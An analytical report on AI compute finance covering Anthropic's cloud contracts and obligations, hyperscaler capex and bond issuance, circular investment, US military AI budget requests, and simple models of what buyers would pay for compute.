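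Anthropic can't simply cut its compute spending if demand falls short, because its three large cloud contracts set minimum payments. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, has very different terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
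| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon over the whole contract or pay the shortfall, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums together come to about $34 billion a year, averaged over their terms. SpaceXAI's capacity will cost more than that, at $3.1 billion a month (about $37 billion a year) once all of it is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would give up this capacity first. Of the contracts Anthropic names, the SpaceXAI contract has the highest average yearly cost and is the easiest to leave.

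According to the amendment of 2 November, the total was $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion (24%) might never come due. One side has the right to end some of these agreements, and others depend on the supplier securing money, buildings or permits. For example, a $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. In such cases, Anthropic avoids the payment but loses the capacity. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, so ending these agreements would do little to reduce payments before then.

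The $213.8 billion probably excludes most of the SpaceXAI money and seems to count only the part of that contract that Anthropic can't avoid. Anthropic then expected to pay $69.8 billion in the first year. Cape Fear Advisors expects $45.8 billion of that to go to firm long-term contracts, and another $4.3 billion is conditional, which leaves nearly $20 billion. SpaceXAI's capacity would cost about that much until the earliest dates Anthropic could leave the contract.

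### Why the reported totals differ

The October version of the filing left the overall total blank, so journalists and analysts estimated it themselves, and their figures differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI make up $389.9 billion of that, counting the SpaceXAI contract in full and the Google contract at its minimum at the time, $114.5 billion. Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, account for most or all of the rest. Kahn's higher figure, up to $750 billion, also includes chip leases. This figure matches the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent for chips in Anthropic's own dedicated facilities, and $150 billion, the top estimate for a further order of Google's TPU chips.

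*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the same TPU order, estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion, to $417 billion of other deals, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's reading that Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of fixed purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started.

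Global Data Center Hub's figures come closest to the later official total:

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases at 30 June 2026 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started at 30 June | $321.4 billion |
| New and amended agreements after 30 June | about $245 billion |
| Sum | about $832 billion |

The newsletter warns against adding these figures because some of them overlap. Still, the sum is within 8% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on 2 November. New deals and leases already in use, less any overlap, could account for the difference. Anthropic leaves the TPU order out of its table of obligations, and it is unclear whether the $900.9 billion includes the order. If it doesn't, Anthropic's plans exceed $1 trillion.

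These totals add up payments over as long as 20 years without discounting them, so they don't measure what Anthropic would pay for compute today. At a discount rate of 9%, for example, a dollar due in 14 years is worth about 30 cents now. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is the better figure to compare with other companies' yearly spending.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from their operating cash flow, but Alphabet no longer can. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion on capex, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It still made a large profit because the cost of equipment is deducted from profit gradually, over the years it is used.

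In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $41.1 billion, far more than its shortfall, by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes (a form of bond). It may soon need the extra money, because it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If its operations again bring in about $42 billion, free cash flow will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. The money raised in the third quarter would just about cover the shortfalls in both quarters.

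Meta's free cash flow was negative too. Its quarterly capex nearly doubled in a year to $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Borrowing has grown with spending. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Bank of England report that Reuters covered in November. That equals about 40% of the four companies' expected capex, although companies also issue bonds to replace old debt.

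Labs have less cash from operations and own few assets, so they mostly rent. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its landlords and suppliers buy the equipment, and many of them borrow the money by showing lenders Anthropic's commitment to pay rent. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a shop that signs a lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to get a bank loan. Other companies therefore owe much of the debt behind Anthropic's compute.

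The arrangement exposes Anthropic to its suppliers' finances as well as its own. Anthropic warns that if those suppliers can't borrow, the capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with many of those companies, which is a reason for caution about his claim. If he is right, hyperscalers can still finance data centres when smaller rivals can't, even if both expect the same return.

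Chipmakers also lend to their customers. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This lets Anthropic use chips before it has the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes and can use them only to cover the rent. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest compounds quarterly. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

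Selling new shares has been the labs' most important source of outside money. On 30 September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, much of it from recent share sales, and could draw another $14.8 billion of credit. Its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic's cash, investments, credit and listing proceeds come to $228 billion. That would pay for three years of compute at the first year's rate, or just under two years at the average rate for late 2027 to 2030, even if Anthropic spent all its revenue from customers on other things.

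The share sale increased how much Anthropic can pay for compute, but not how much it is willing to pay. A lab that can raise $81 billion in one listing can buy compute based on its own estimate of what it will be worth, but it also depends on shareholders continuing to agree with that estimate.

### Circular financing

Some of this money comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier.

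Suppose, for example, that Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares, and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's computing services. Amazon gets its cash back, minus the cost of running the servers. It also records $5 billion of new cloud revenue and holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares. If other investors see both businesses growing and pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon records a gain on its stake too. In effect, Amazon has exchanged computing for shares, which can be a sensible trade. But the $5 billion of revenue doesn't show what AI's customers will pay, because none of it came from Anthropic's customers.

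In April 2026, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. That month, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets.

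These sums put a rough limit on how circular the spending is. Amazon's $20 billion is 18% of the minimum that Anthropic owes it, and Google's $30 billion is 25% of the minimum in its own contract. Even if Anthropic draws all of it, at least three-quarters of the money for each contract has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. (Both companies also invested in earlier years, which would raise the shares somewhat.)

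The larger risk is probably a fall in the value of the stakes. Amazon values its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than it expects to spend on capex in 2026 and more than twice what Anthropic has promised to pay it. Most of the holding is in the convertible notes, which Amazon values at $146.2 billion and Anthropic values at $130.5 billion for the same date. If demand for Anthropic's models fell, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and much of this holding's value in the same year, while it had new data centres to fill.

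### Can revenue support the borrowing?

The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November 2026. According to Reuters, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and argued that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. It also said that share prices were still stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

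The argument for the borrowing is that revenue is growing fast. Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), an increase of about $62 billion at an annual rate. Alphabet spent about $132 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, that is about $26 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Google can pay for the equipment if it keeps half of the extra revenue after running costs.

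This calculation is rough and could err in either direction. Equipment from earlier years produced much of the new revenue, while some of the equipment bought in 2026 is not running yet and will add revenue later. Alphabet also uses part of the equipment for search and its own models. Some of Google's cloud customers pay with investors' money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss in its latest quarter, and its minimum payments to Google average $4.1 billion a quarter, equivalent to 13% of Google's cloud revenue.

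Meta's results are less encouraging. The company has no cloud business on the scale of the other three, so it must recover most of its spending through advertising and new products. Its revenue grew by 26% in the year to the third quarter, but costs grew by 68% and operating income fell by 37%, according to Meta (2026). Legal settlements account for billions of dollars of the extra cost, so AI is only part of the explanation. Meta has told investors to expect slower returns from AI than from its established business.

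Alphabet remains very profitable and could reverse its negative free cash flow within a year or two by building less. The specialised cloud companies that borrow against one or two labs' contracts do not have such profits to fall back on, so any defaults would probably start with them.

### Will business customers keep paying?

All of these financing arrangements eventually rely on businesses paying for AI. So far, Anthropic's business customers have increased their spending quickly. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over twelve months, more than 1,900 had exceeded $1 million, and about 250 had exceeded $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times what the same customers had spent a year earlier.

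A ninefold rise can't continue for long. It partly reflects how little many customers spent at the start, since a company's bill can rise ninefold when it moves from a small trial to regular use. Another such rise would depend on how much the models save or earn for the company, which Anthropic's sales figures don't measure.

Most of this spending is metered. About $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage. Every task adds to a metered bill, unlike tasks within the limits of a flat subscription, so finance departments have a reason to ask which ones are worth paying for. Metered revenue is therefore better evidence of willingness to pay than subscription revenue, but it can also fall faster because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

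Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only 15% of what it owes for compute in the year from October. Customers who pay by usage are charged more but remain free to leave, while Anthropic has given up much of its freedom to leave its own suppliers.

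AI companies may also lose revenue for reasons unrelated to demand. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy. If it enforces the policy fully, it will have to replace that revenue.

Price cuts are a more general threat, and Anthropic lists them among its risks. If competition forced a lab that spends 58% of its revenue on compute to cut prices by 30%, and usage stayed the same, compute would rise to 83% of revenue. Usage would have to grow by 43% to restore the lost revenue, and serving it would take more compute unless the models had also become cheaper to run. The lab could have more users and need more chips than ever, but find it harder to pay for them.

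## How much do governments and militaries spend on AI compute?

The US military asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, about 6% of what the four largest hyperscalers expected to invest in 2026. The programme had no funding the year before, and Congress has shown little sign of approving the money.

### What the Pentagon requested and received

The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress provides most military money as *discretionary* funding, through bills it must pass every year. The Trump administration has also sought large amounts of *mandatory* funding, which comes from a separate law and can cover several years. To pass that law, the administration relies on reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority.

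In fiscal 2025 the Department of Defense had $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion for AI, according to GovExec (2025), a publisher that covers the US government. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, but most of that was for drones, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. It requested $1.2 billion of the total for software to make different kinds of drones work together, and $200 million for AI and automation alone.

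No reliable public total exists for what the department received for AI that year, because some AI spending is part of programmes for aircraft, intelligence and logistics. Congress provided about $1.01 trillion for the whole military, $151.5 billion of it mandatory, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The law that provided the mandatory money set aside funds for a few AI projects, such as $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command and $200 million for AI to speed up audits.

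The request for fiscal 2027 separates compute from other things more clearly.

| Part of the 2027 request | Amount | How much of it is compute |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion | Nearly all, counting buildings |
| Putting AI into equipment and daily work | $6.8 billion | An unknown part |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Probably little |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | An unknown part |
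| Remainder, not itemised | $1.2 billion | Unknown |
| **AI and command systems, total** | **$58.5 billion** | |
| Drones and other autonomous systems (separate) | $54.0 billion | Very little |

The $58.5 billion that the department calls an investment in AI includes some command software, because Maven and the Joint Fires Network appear under the same heading as AI compute. Both are software systems that help commanders combine information and direct weapons.

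The $46 billion would pay for government-owned data centres, some capacity that contractors own and operate, regional computing centres near military commands, and containers of chips that units can take into the field. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) justifies the programme by arguing that the military's practice of buying small, unconnected GPU clusters is inefficient and too expensive. It doesn't break the sum down into chips, buildings and power, or into training and inference. Another $2.4 billion, for "AI-enabled deterrence", is classified.

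Other reports give smaller figures for the same programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and a first fleet of GPUs. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers a $4.2 billion procurement line that had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026. Both amounts are probably parts of the $46 billion that fall under different accounts. If they don't overlap, they total $33.7 billion, which leaves $12.3 billion unexplained.

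At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, $46 billion would build about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. The military would get less, because hardened buildings cost more and several small sites cost more than one large one. The system would still be large by any government's standards and comparable to a single big commercial campus.

### Why the money may not arrive

All of the $46 billion is mandatory funding, part of a $350 billion package that depends on a new reconciliation law. By August 2026, the congressional committees working on the defence budget had not addressed the package, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the package's fate and size uncertain. In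 September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Congress had passed a stopgap to fund the Pentagon until 11 December but had still not acted on the reconciliation request.

The Senate's own bill is a better guide to what Congress will pay for. Of the $350 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money, it moves nearly $69 billion, about a fifth, into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the most prominence to weapons that the military was already buying (munitions, missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones) rather than to AI compute.

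The senators may still think AI compute is valuable. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with "one-time infusions of cash", and a data centre needs electricity, staff and new chips every year after it opens. But a government's willingness to pay depends on people who control different steps of the decision. The department's request is weak evidence that it thinks a cluster is worth $46 billion, since officials asking for someone else's money have little reason to ask for less. Until Congress agrees, the government as a whole has not shown that it would pay anything close to that sum.

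### What federal contracts show

Contracts provide a separate measure of spending. Gregory Dawson, James Denford and Kevin Desouza have tracked federal AI contracts since 2022 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, most recently in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* They sort the contracts by agency, supplier and industry, using data from Leadership Connect, a company that compiles information on government. For each contract they record the money *obligated*, which the government is legally committed to pay, and the *potential value*, which it would pay if it used every option and placed every order the contract allows.

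| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 961 | 1,743 |
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of the potential value, as Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, report. The Department of Commerce comes next with $197 million. (In a later article, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, give the 2024 obligations as $355 million. That is probably a slip, because their growth rate of 966% only fits $675 million, which an earlier Brookings study also gives.)

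The government has obligated only 8% of the $91.8 billion in potential contract value, and it can let most of these contracts lapse without paying the rest. The contracts run for several years, so neither the potential total nor the obligated total is an annual budget.

Little of this money is for compute. Almost all of it (98%) is classified as either professional and technical services or information, and the suppliers with the largest totals include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and other software and consulting firms. Some of what they charge covers the cloud computing their products use, but the contract data don't show how much. Even if all $7.2 billion had been spent on compute, it would be less than the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

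### Do the Pentagon's AI orders have money behind them?

In June 2026 the White House directed agencies to adopt AI faster, through an executive order and a national security memorandum. A month later Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argued that the military lacked the money to comply. Commands mostly pay for AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training, repairs and fuel. The war with Iran, which began in February, had drained those accounts. The Pentagon's comptroller put the war's cost at $29 billion by May, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

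The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey found nothing in the request set aside for the AI software that the June orders require. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and acknowledges the commercial interest. The argument is also incomplete, because a lack of dedicated funding doesn't rule out spending. Emergency money for fuel and repairs frees other money in the same accounts, and a commander who values AI software highly could spend it on that. But Lackey is right about how the accounts work, and the same problem applies to compute that the military rents or pays for by the token, since those are running costs too. A presidential order can make an agency willing to pay more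 for AI without giving it more money to spend.

### How a military buys compute

Governments most visibly pay for AI compute through contracts with AI labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The labs agreed to develop prototypes for national security work, and the price covers models, engineers and compute together. The $800 million total is a ceiling, like the potential values in the Brookings data. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models.

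Cloud contracts are larger. Since December 2022 the US Department of Defense has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. The contract covers computing at every level of secrecy, including on networks cut off from the public internet. Military offices can use it for AI, email or payroll, so the published ceiling doesn't show how much is spent on AI.

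Owning data centres, as the AI Arsenal plan proposes, costs far more upfront than renting. It makes sense for work that is too secret for shared facilities, or for steady work that will keep the chips busy for years. The plan also includes "flexible commercial surge capacity", so the military wouldn't have to own enough chips for its busiest week. Suppose a command needs 10,000 GPUs all year and another 10,000 for one month. Renting the extra GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $15 million. Buying them at $50,000 each, including servers and networking, costs $500 million. This difference explains why a military would want to own some chips and rent others, provided the rented chips are available in a crisis, when other customers may want them too.

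### Land, loans and guarantees

A government can also help companies build compute without buying any. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction and lease the land. US law generally requires them to pay at least market rent, but the military can accept some services and building work instead of cash.

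For example, suppose a company would pay $20 million a year for a site on a military base with a good power connection, and the base accepts reserved computing worth $20 million instead. The military has given up $20 million in rent to get compute, but its budget shows no purchase, and nobody was expecting the rent.

Loans can be much larger. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies whose products matter for defence, and the Pentagon has discussed a loan with Fluidstack, which builds data centres for AI labs. For fiscal 2027, the office requested $20 billion to support up to $200 billion of lending. The $20 billion is the *credit subsidy*, the amount the government expects to lose on the loans over their life, in today's money. At that 10% ratio, a $5 billion data centre loan would appear in the budget as $500 million, under the defence industrial base rather than AI.

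The borrower gains a different amount, which depends on what private lenders would have offered. A data-centre company that borrows $5 billion from the government at 5%, instead of from private lenders at 9%, saves $200 million in interest in the first year. If private lenders had refused to lend, the company might not build the site without the government loan.

A guarantee costs even less at first. Suppose the government promises to repay a private lender's $5 billion loan if the borrower can't, the chance of default is 5%, and the lender would recover half its money in a default. The expected cost is $5 billion × 0.05 × 0.5 = $125 million, but the government could still have to pay as much as $5 billion.

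Adding these loans to the military's compute spending would overstate it, though. The $200 billion also has to cover minerals, batteries and many other industries, and most borrowers will probably repay. The data centres may mainly serve commercial customers. Fluidstack, for instance, is building sites for Anthropic, so a loan to it could increase the computing power of a lab whose models the Pentagon has decided to stop using. Land and loans do show that a government would accept some cost or risk for more domestic capacity, which an analyst who looks only at budget lines labelled AI will miss.

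### Why public budgets respond slowly

When demand for its models rose in 2026, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of extra capacity within a quarter. Militaries usually can't add capacity that quickly. The Pentagon published its fiscal 2027 budget request in April 2026. If convincing evidence had emerged in May that compute had become more valuable, officials could have asked for more in the fiscal 2028 request, but the money would have arrived in October 2027 at the earliest, 17 months later. A large data centre would take two more years to build, so its chips would start running in late 2029.

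Congress often lengthens the wait by passing stopgap funding, under which agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and can't start new programmes. This works for existing programmes but is a serious obstacle for AI infrastructure, which received nothing in fiscal 2026. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under stopgap funding for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Officials can move money between accounts or request emergency funds, but large transfers need approval from Congress, and emergencies such as the Iran war compete for the same money.

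Procurement rules can delay government purchases of computing by years. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and replaced it with the four-company contract of December 2022. The department had wanted one modern cloud for all levels of secrecy and waited more than three extra years for it. The rules protect taxpayers from favouritism, and competition can lower the price, but these benefits do little to offset the delay if the buyer needs a capability early. The Pentagon now uses more flexible agreements for prototypes, including its 2025 awards to the labs.

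A military can be short of suitable compute even when commercial customers have too much, because classified work requires data centres with security accreditation. Before a data centre can handle top-secret work, inspectors have to approve the building, the network and the software, and many of the staff need clearances. The unsold servers that appeared on the rental market in November 2026 were therefore of little use for classified work, however cheap they became.

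A military with its own accredited data centres still needs AI models to run in them. US frontier models come from private labs, and the government would have to spend billions to train a comparable one itself. Congress has started to look at this dependence. In October, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would have the defence secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

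### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026 over how the military could use the company's models, and price had little to do with it. Officials wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys, within the law.

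In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, giving the military six months to phase them out, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. At about the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work. In September the Pentagon was preparing to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule the move would take about seven months, even though officials had sped it up.

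A buyer that switches suppliers over terms of use is paying for better terms, and the cost can be estimated. Suppose one model saves a military $300 million a year and a rival saves $250 million, both at the same price. Moving to the rival costs $60 million in new software, testing and accreditation. A military that switches to escape the first supplier's restrictions gives up $110 million in the first year, so freedom from them must be worth at least that much to it. (These figures are invented, and a real government may also want to make an example of a supplier, which would be a separate reason to switch.)

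Anthropic's award was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing it would hardly affect what the company can spend on compute. The supply-chain label was a larger threat because it could drive away defence contractors that also use Anthropic's models. A military that accounts for so little of a lab's sales can't expect to set terms through its purchases alone, and the US government used its legal powers instead.

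The dispute also changes the case for government-owned compute. Owning a data centre would protect the military if a cloud company withdrew its service, but it wouldn't give the military the right to run a lab's model without the lab's consent. A government that wanted full control would have to use a freely downloadable model, which may be less capable, or pay to train its own.

### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

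Other governments publish fewer details about military AI, so most available comparisons are of civilian programmes. The dollar amounts below use exchange rates at the time of each announcement.

| Government | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | June 2025 | about $56 billion | Bank of America's forecast of government capital spending on AI in 2025 |
| European Union | February 2025 | about $21 billion | Planned public and private fund for up to five very large AI data centres |
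| United Kingdom | June 2025 | about $1.4 billion | Expanding public research compute twentyfold by 2030 |

The British figure is the closest to a pure public compute budget. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 36 megawatts, which is enough for university researchers but far too little for a frontier lab. The government has also promised about $1 billion for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will support many kinds of science besides AI.

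The European fund is much larger, but the amount the European Commission announced is a target that depends partly on private investment. Each planned site would have around 100,000 advanced chips. By the time the sites open, the leading labs will probably be using several times that many for a single model.

China's total is the least certain because it is a bank's forecast rather than a budget, and it covers more than compute. State-owned telephone companies and local governments also build data centres, and some cities give companies vouchers to rent them, so public spending is hard to separate from private spending. US export controls also keep many of the best chips out of China, so Chinese agencies may be willing to pay for much more frontier compute than they can buy.

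## How does the expected impact of AI set what a buyer will pay?

How much a buyer will pay for compute depends on what it expects to earn, save or win with the resulting AI. The simplest case is a lab that trains one model and sells access to it.

### When does a training run pay for itself?

The lab should train the model if

*(price per unit of use − cost of serving it) × discounted lifetime use ≥ cost of training*

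Discounted lifetime use is the number of units the lab expects to sell before customers abandon the model, with later units counting for less. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) applies this rule to the AI supplier in its economic model of local service firms.

Suppose a lab charges $3 per million tokens and serving them costs $1, leaving a $2 margin. Ignoring discounting, a model that cost $1 billion to train has to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even, which takes 250 days at 2 trillion tokens a day. If a competitor forces the price down to $2, the margin halves and breaking even takes 500 days, and by then customers may have moved to a newer model.

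Once a lab has trained a model, it should keep selling access as long as the price covers the cost of serving the model. The lab can therefore make a profit on each token without recovering what it spent on training.

The price depends on what the model is worth to customers. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the compute and the time a person spends checking and correcting the result together cost no more than having a person do the task. Suppose a task takes an hour for an employee who is paid $60 an hour. If checking and correcting the AI's work takes 12 minutes, which costs $12, the firm will pay up to $48 for the AI. If it takes 45 minutes, the firm will pay only up to $15. A more reliable model can therefore sell for much more, even if it can't do any new tasks.

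The savings also have to cover the cost of any reorganisation a firm needs before it can use the AI. If the AI in this example costs $5 per task and needs 12 minutes of checking, it saves $43 per task, and a $100,000 integration project pays off after about 2,300 tasks.

Hao and Merrill use a similar comparison of revenue and cost to calculate how fast a profit-maximising lab would increase its training budget. The rate depends on how quickly further improvements in quality become less valuable to customers. In their default case, given recent progress in hardware and algorithms, the budget can grow at most 4.1-fold a year. If each step in quality adds as much to the price as the one before, the limit is 7.6-fold. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, so they conclude that, in the default case, labs are expanding too fast to maximise profit.

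But the 5-fold figure counts operations, while the formula limits growth in spending. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which is within the default limit. If hardware stopped improving, the limit would drop to 3-fold, and that growth would exceed it. The calculation also treats the lab as a monopolist, so it leaves out anything a lab spends to keep up with competitors.

### What is it worth to automate work a year sooner?

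A lab may also pay for compute because it expects to build AI that can do most human work. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's total labour pay at about $50 trillion a year. A rough value for getting such a system earlier is

*yearly labour pay × years gained × chance of success × share captured*

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of bringing full automation forward by one year, and the firm behind it would capture 5% of the value. The firm would pay up to $50 trillion × 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = $250 billion. A buyer that counted the whole gain to society would leave out the 5% share and pay up to $5 trillion.

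The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Firm would pay up to | Buyer counting the whole gain would pay up to |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $250 billion | $5 trillion |
| Labour pay is $60 trillion | $300 billion | $6 trillion |
| AI can do only half the work, measured by pay | $125 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Automation comes three months sooner | $63 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| The chance of success is 1% | $25 billion | $500 billion |
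| The firm captures 1% | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| The gain is ten years away, discounted at 9% | $106 billion | $2.1 trillion |

Because the inputs multiply, small differences in each produce large differences in the total. A firm that sees a 1% chance that AI will do half the work, and expects to capture 1% of the gain, would pay only $2.5 billion. The amount also depends on the discount rate. A government that discounted the future at 2% would still pay $4.1 trillion for a gain ten years away.

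The chance of success is the hardest input to estimate. It is the chance that this spending brings automation forward, and it is easily confused with the chance that automation happens at all, which can be far higher. A firm that is certain automation is coming, but thinks its spending won't change the date, should pay nothing to speed it up. It might still pay to be the company that sells the system.

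By the same formula, even a small chance of bringing automation forward can justify a large investment. If the four largest hyperscalers could jointly capture 20% of labour pay, one year of automation would be worth $10 trillion to them. The roughly $730 billion they expected to invest in 2026 would then be worthwhile if it had a 7.3% chance of bringing automation forward by a year, even if it earned nothing else. They also earn money from cloud customers and advertising, so the chance they need could be much lower. Their budgets are therefore poor evidence that they expect AI to replace most workers soon.

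Labour pay is only a stand-in for the benefit to society. If AI takes over a $50,000 job and the worker finds no other job, the employer saves the wages and the worker loses them, but the economy produces no more. Society gains from what displaced workers go on to do and from work that was previously too expensive. That gain could be smaller than $50 trillion a year, or much larger if AI systems do far more work than today's labour force. The net benefit is the gain minus the cost of running the AI.

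A 2024 calculation in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* avoids using labour pay. It estimates how much of its yearly consumption a country would give up to have full automation in 20 years instead of 30. Consumption stays flat until automation and is unlimited afterwards. Extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, so even an unlimited amount has a finite value. The share of consumption that the country would be willing to live on is

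*(1 − 0.98²¹) ÷ (1 − 0.98³¹) = 0.74*

where 0.98 is the weight people give to each year relative to the one before. The country would therefore give up 26% of its consumption every year, which for the United States came to about $4.7 trillion. If people discounted the future at 5% a year instead of 2%, the sacrifice would be 17%. If it had only a 10% chance of bringing automation forward, it would be about 2.6%, or roughly $480 billion a year.

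Epoch AI describes these assumptions as aggressive. The most aggressive is unlimited consumption, because it makes the loss from waiting ten extra years extremely large.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI later built GATE, a much more detailed model of how much the world should invest in AI. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, divides the model into three modules.

The AI development module converts money into effective compute. The money can go on chips, chip factories and data centres, or on research into better chips and algorithms. Research becomes less productive as the easier improvements run out, and building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly.

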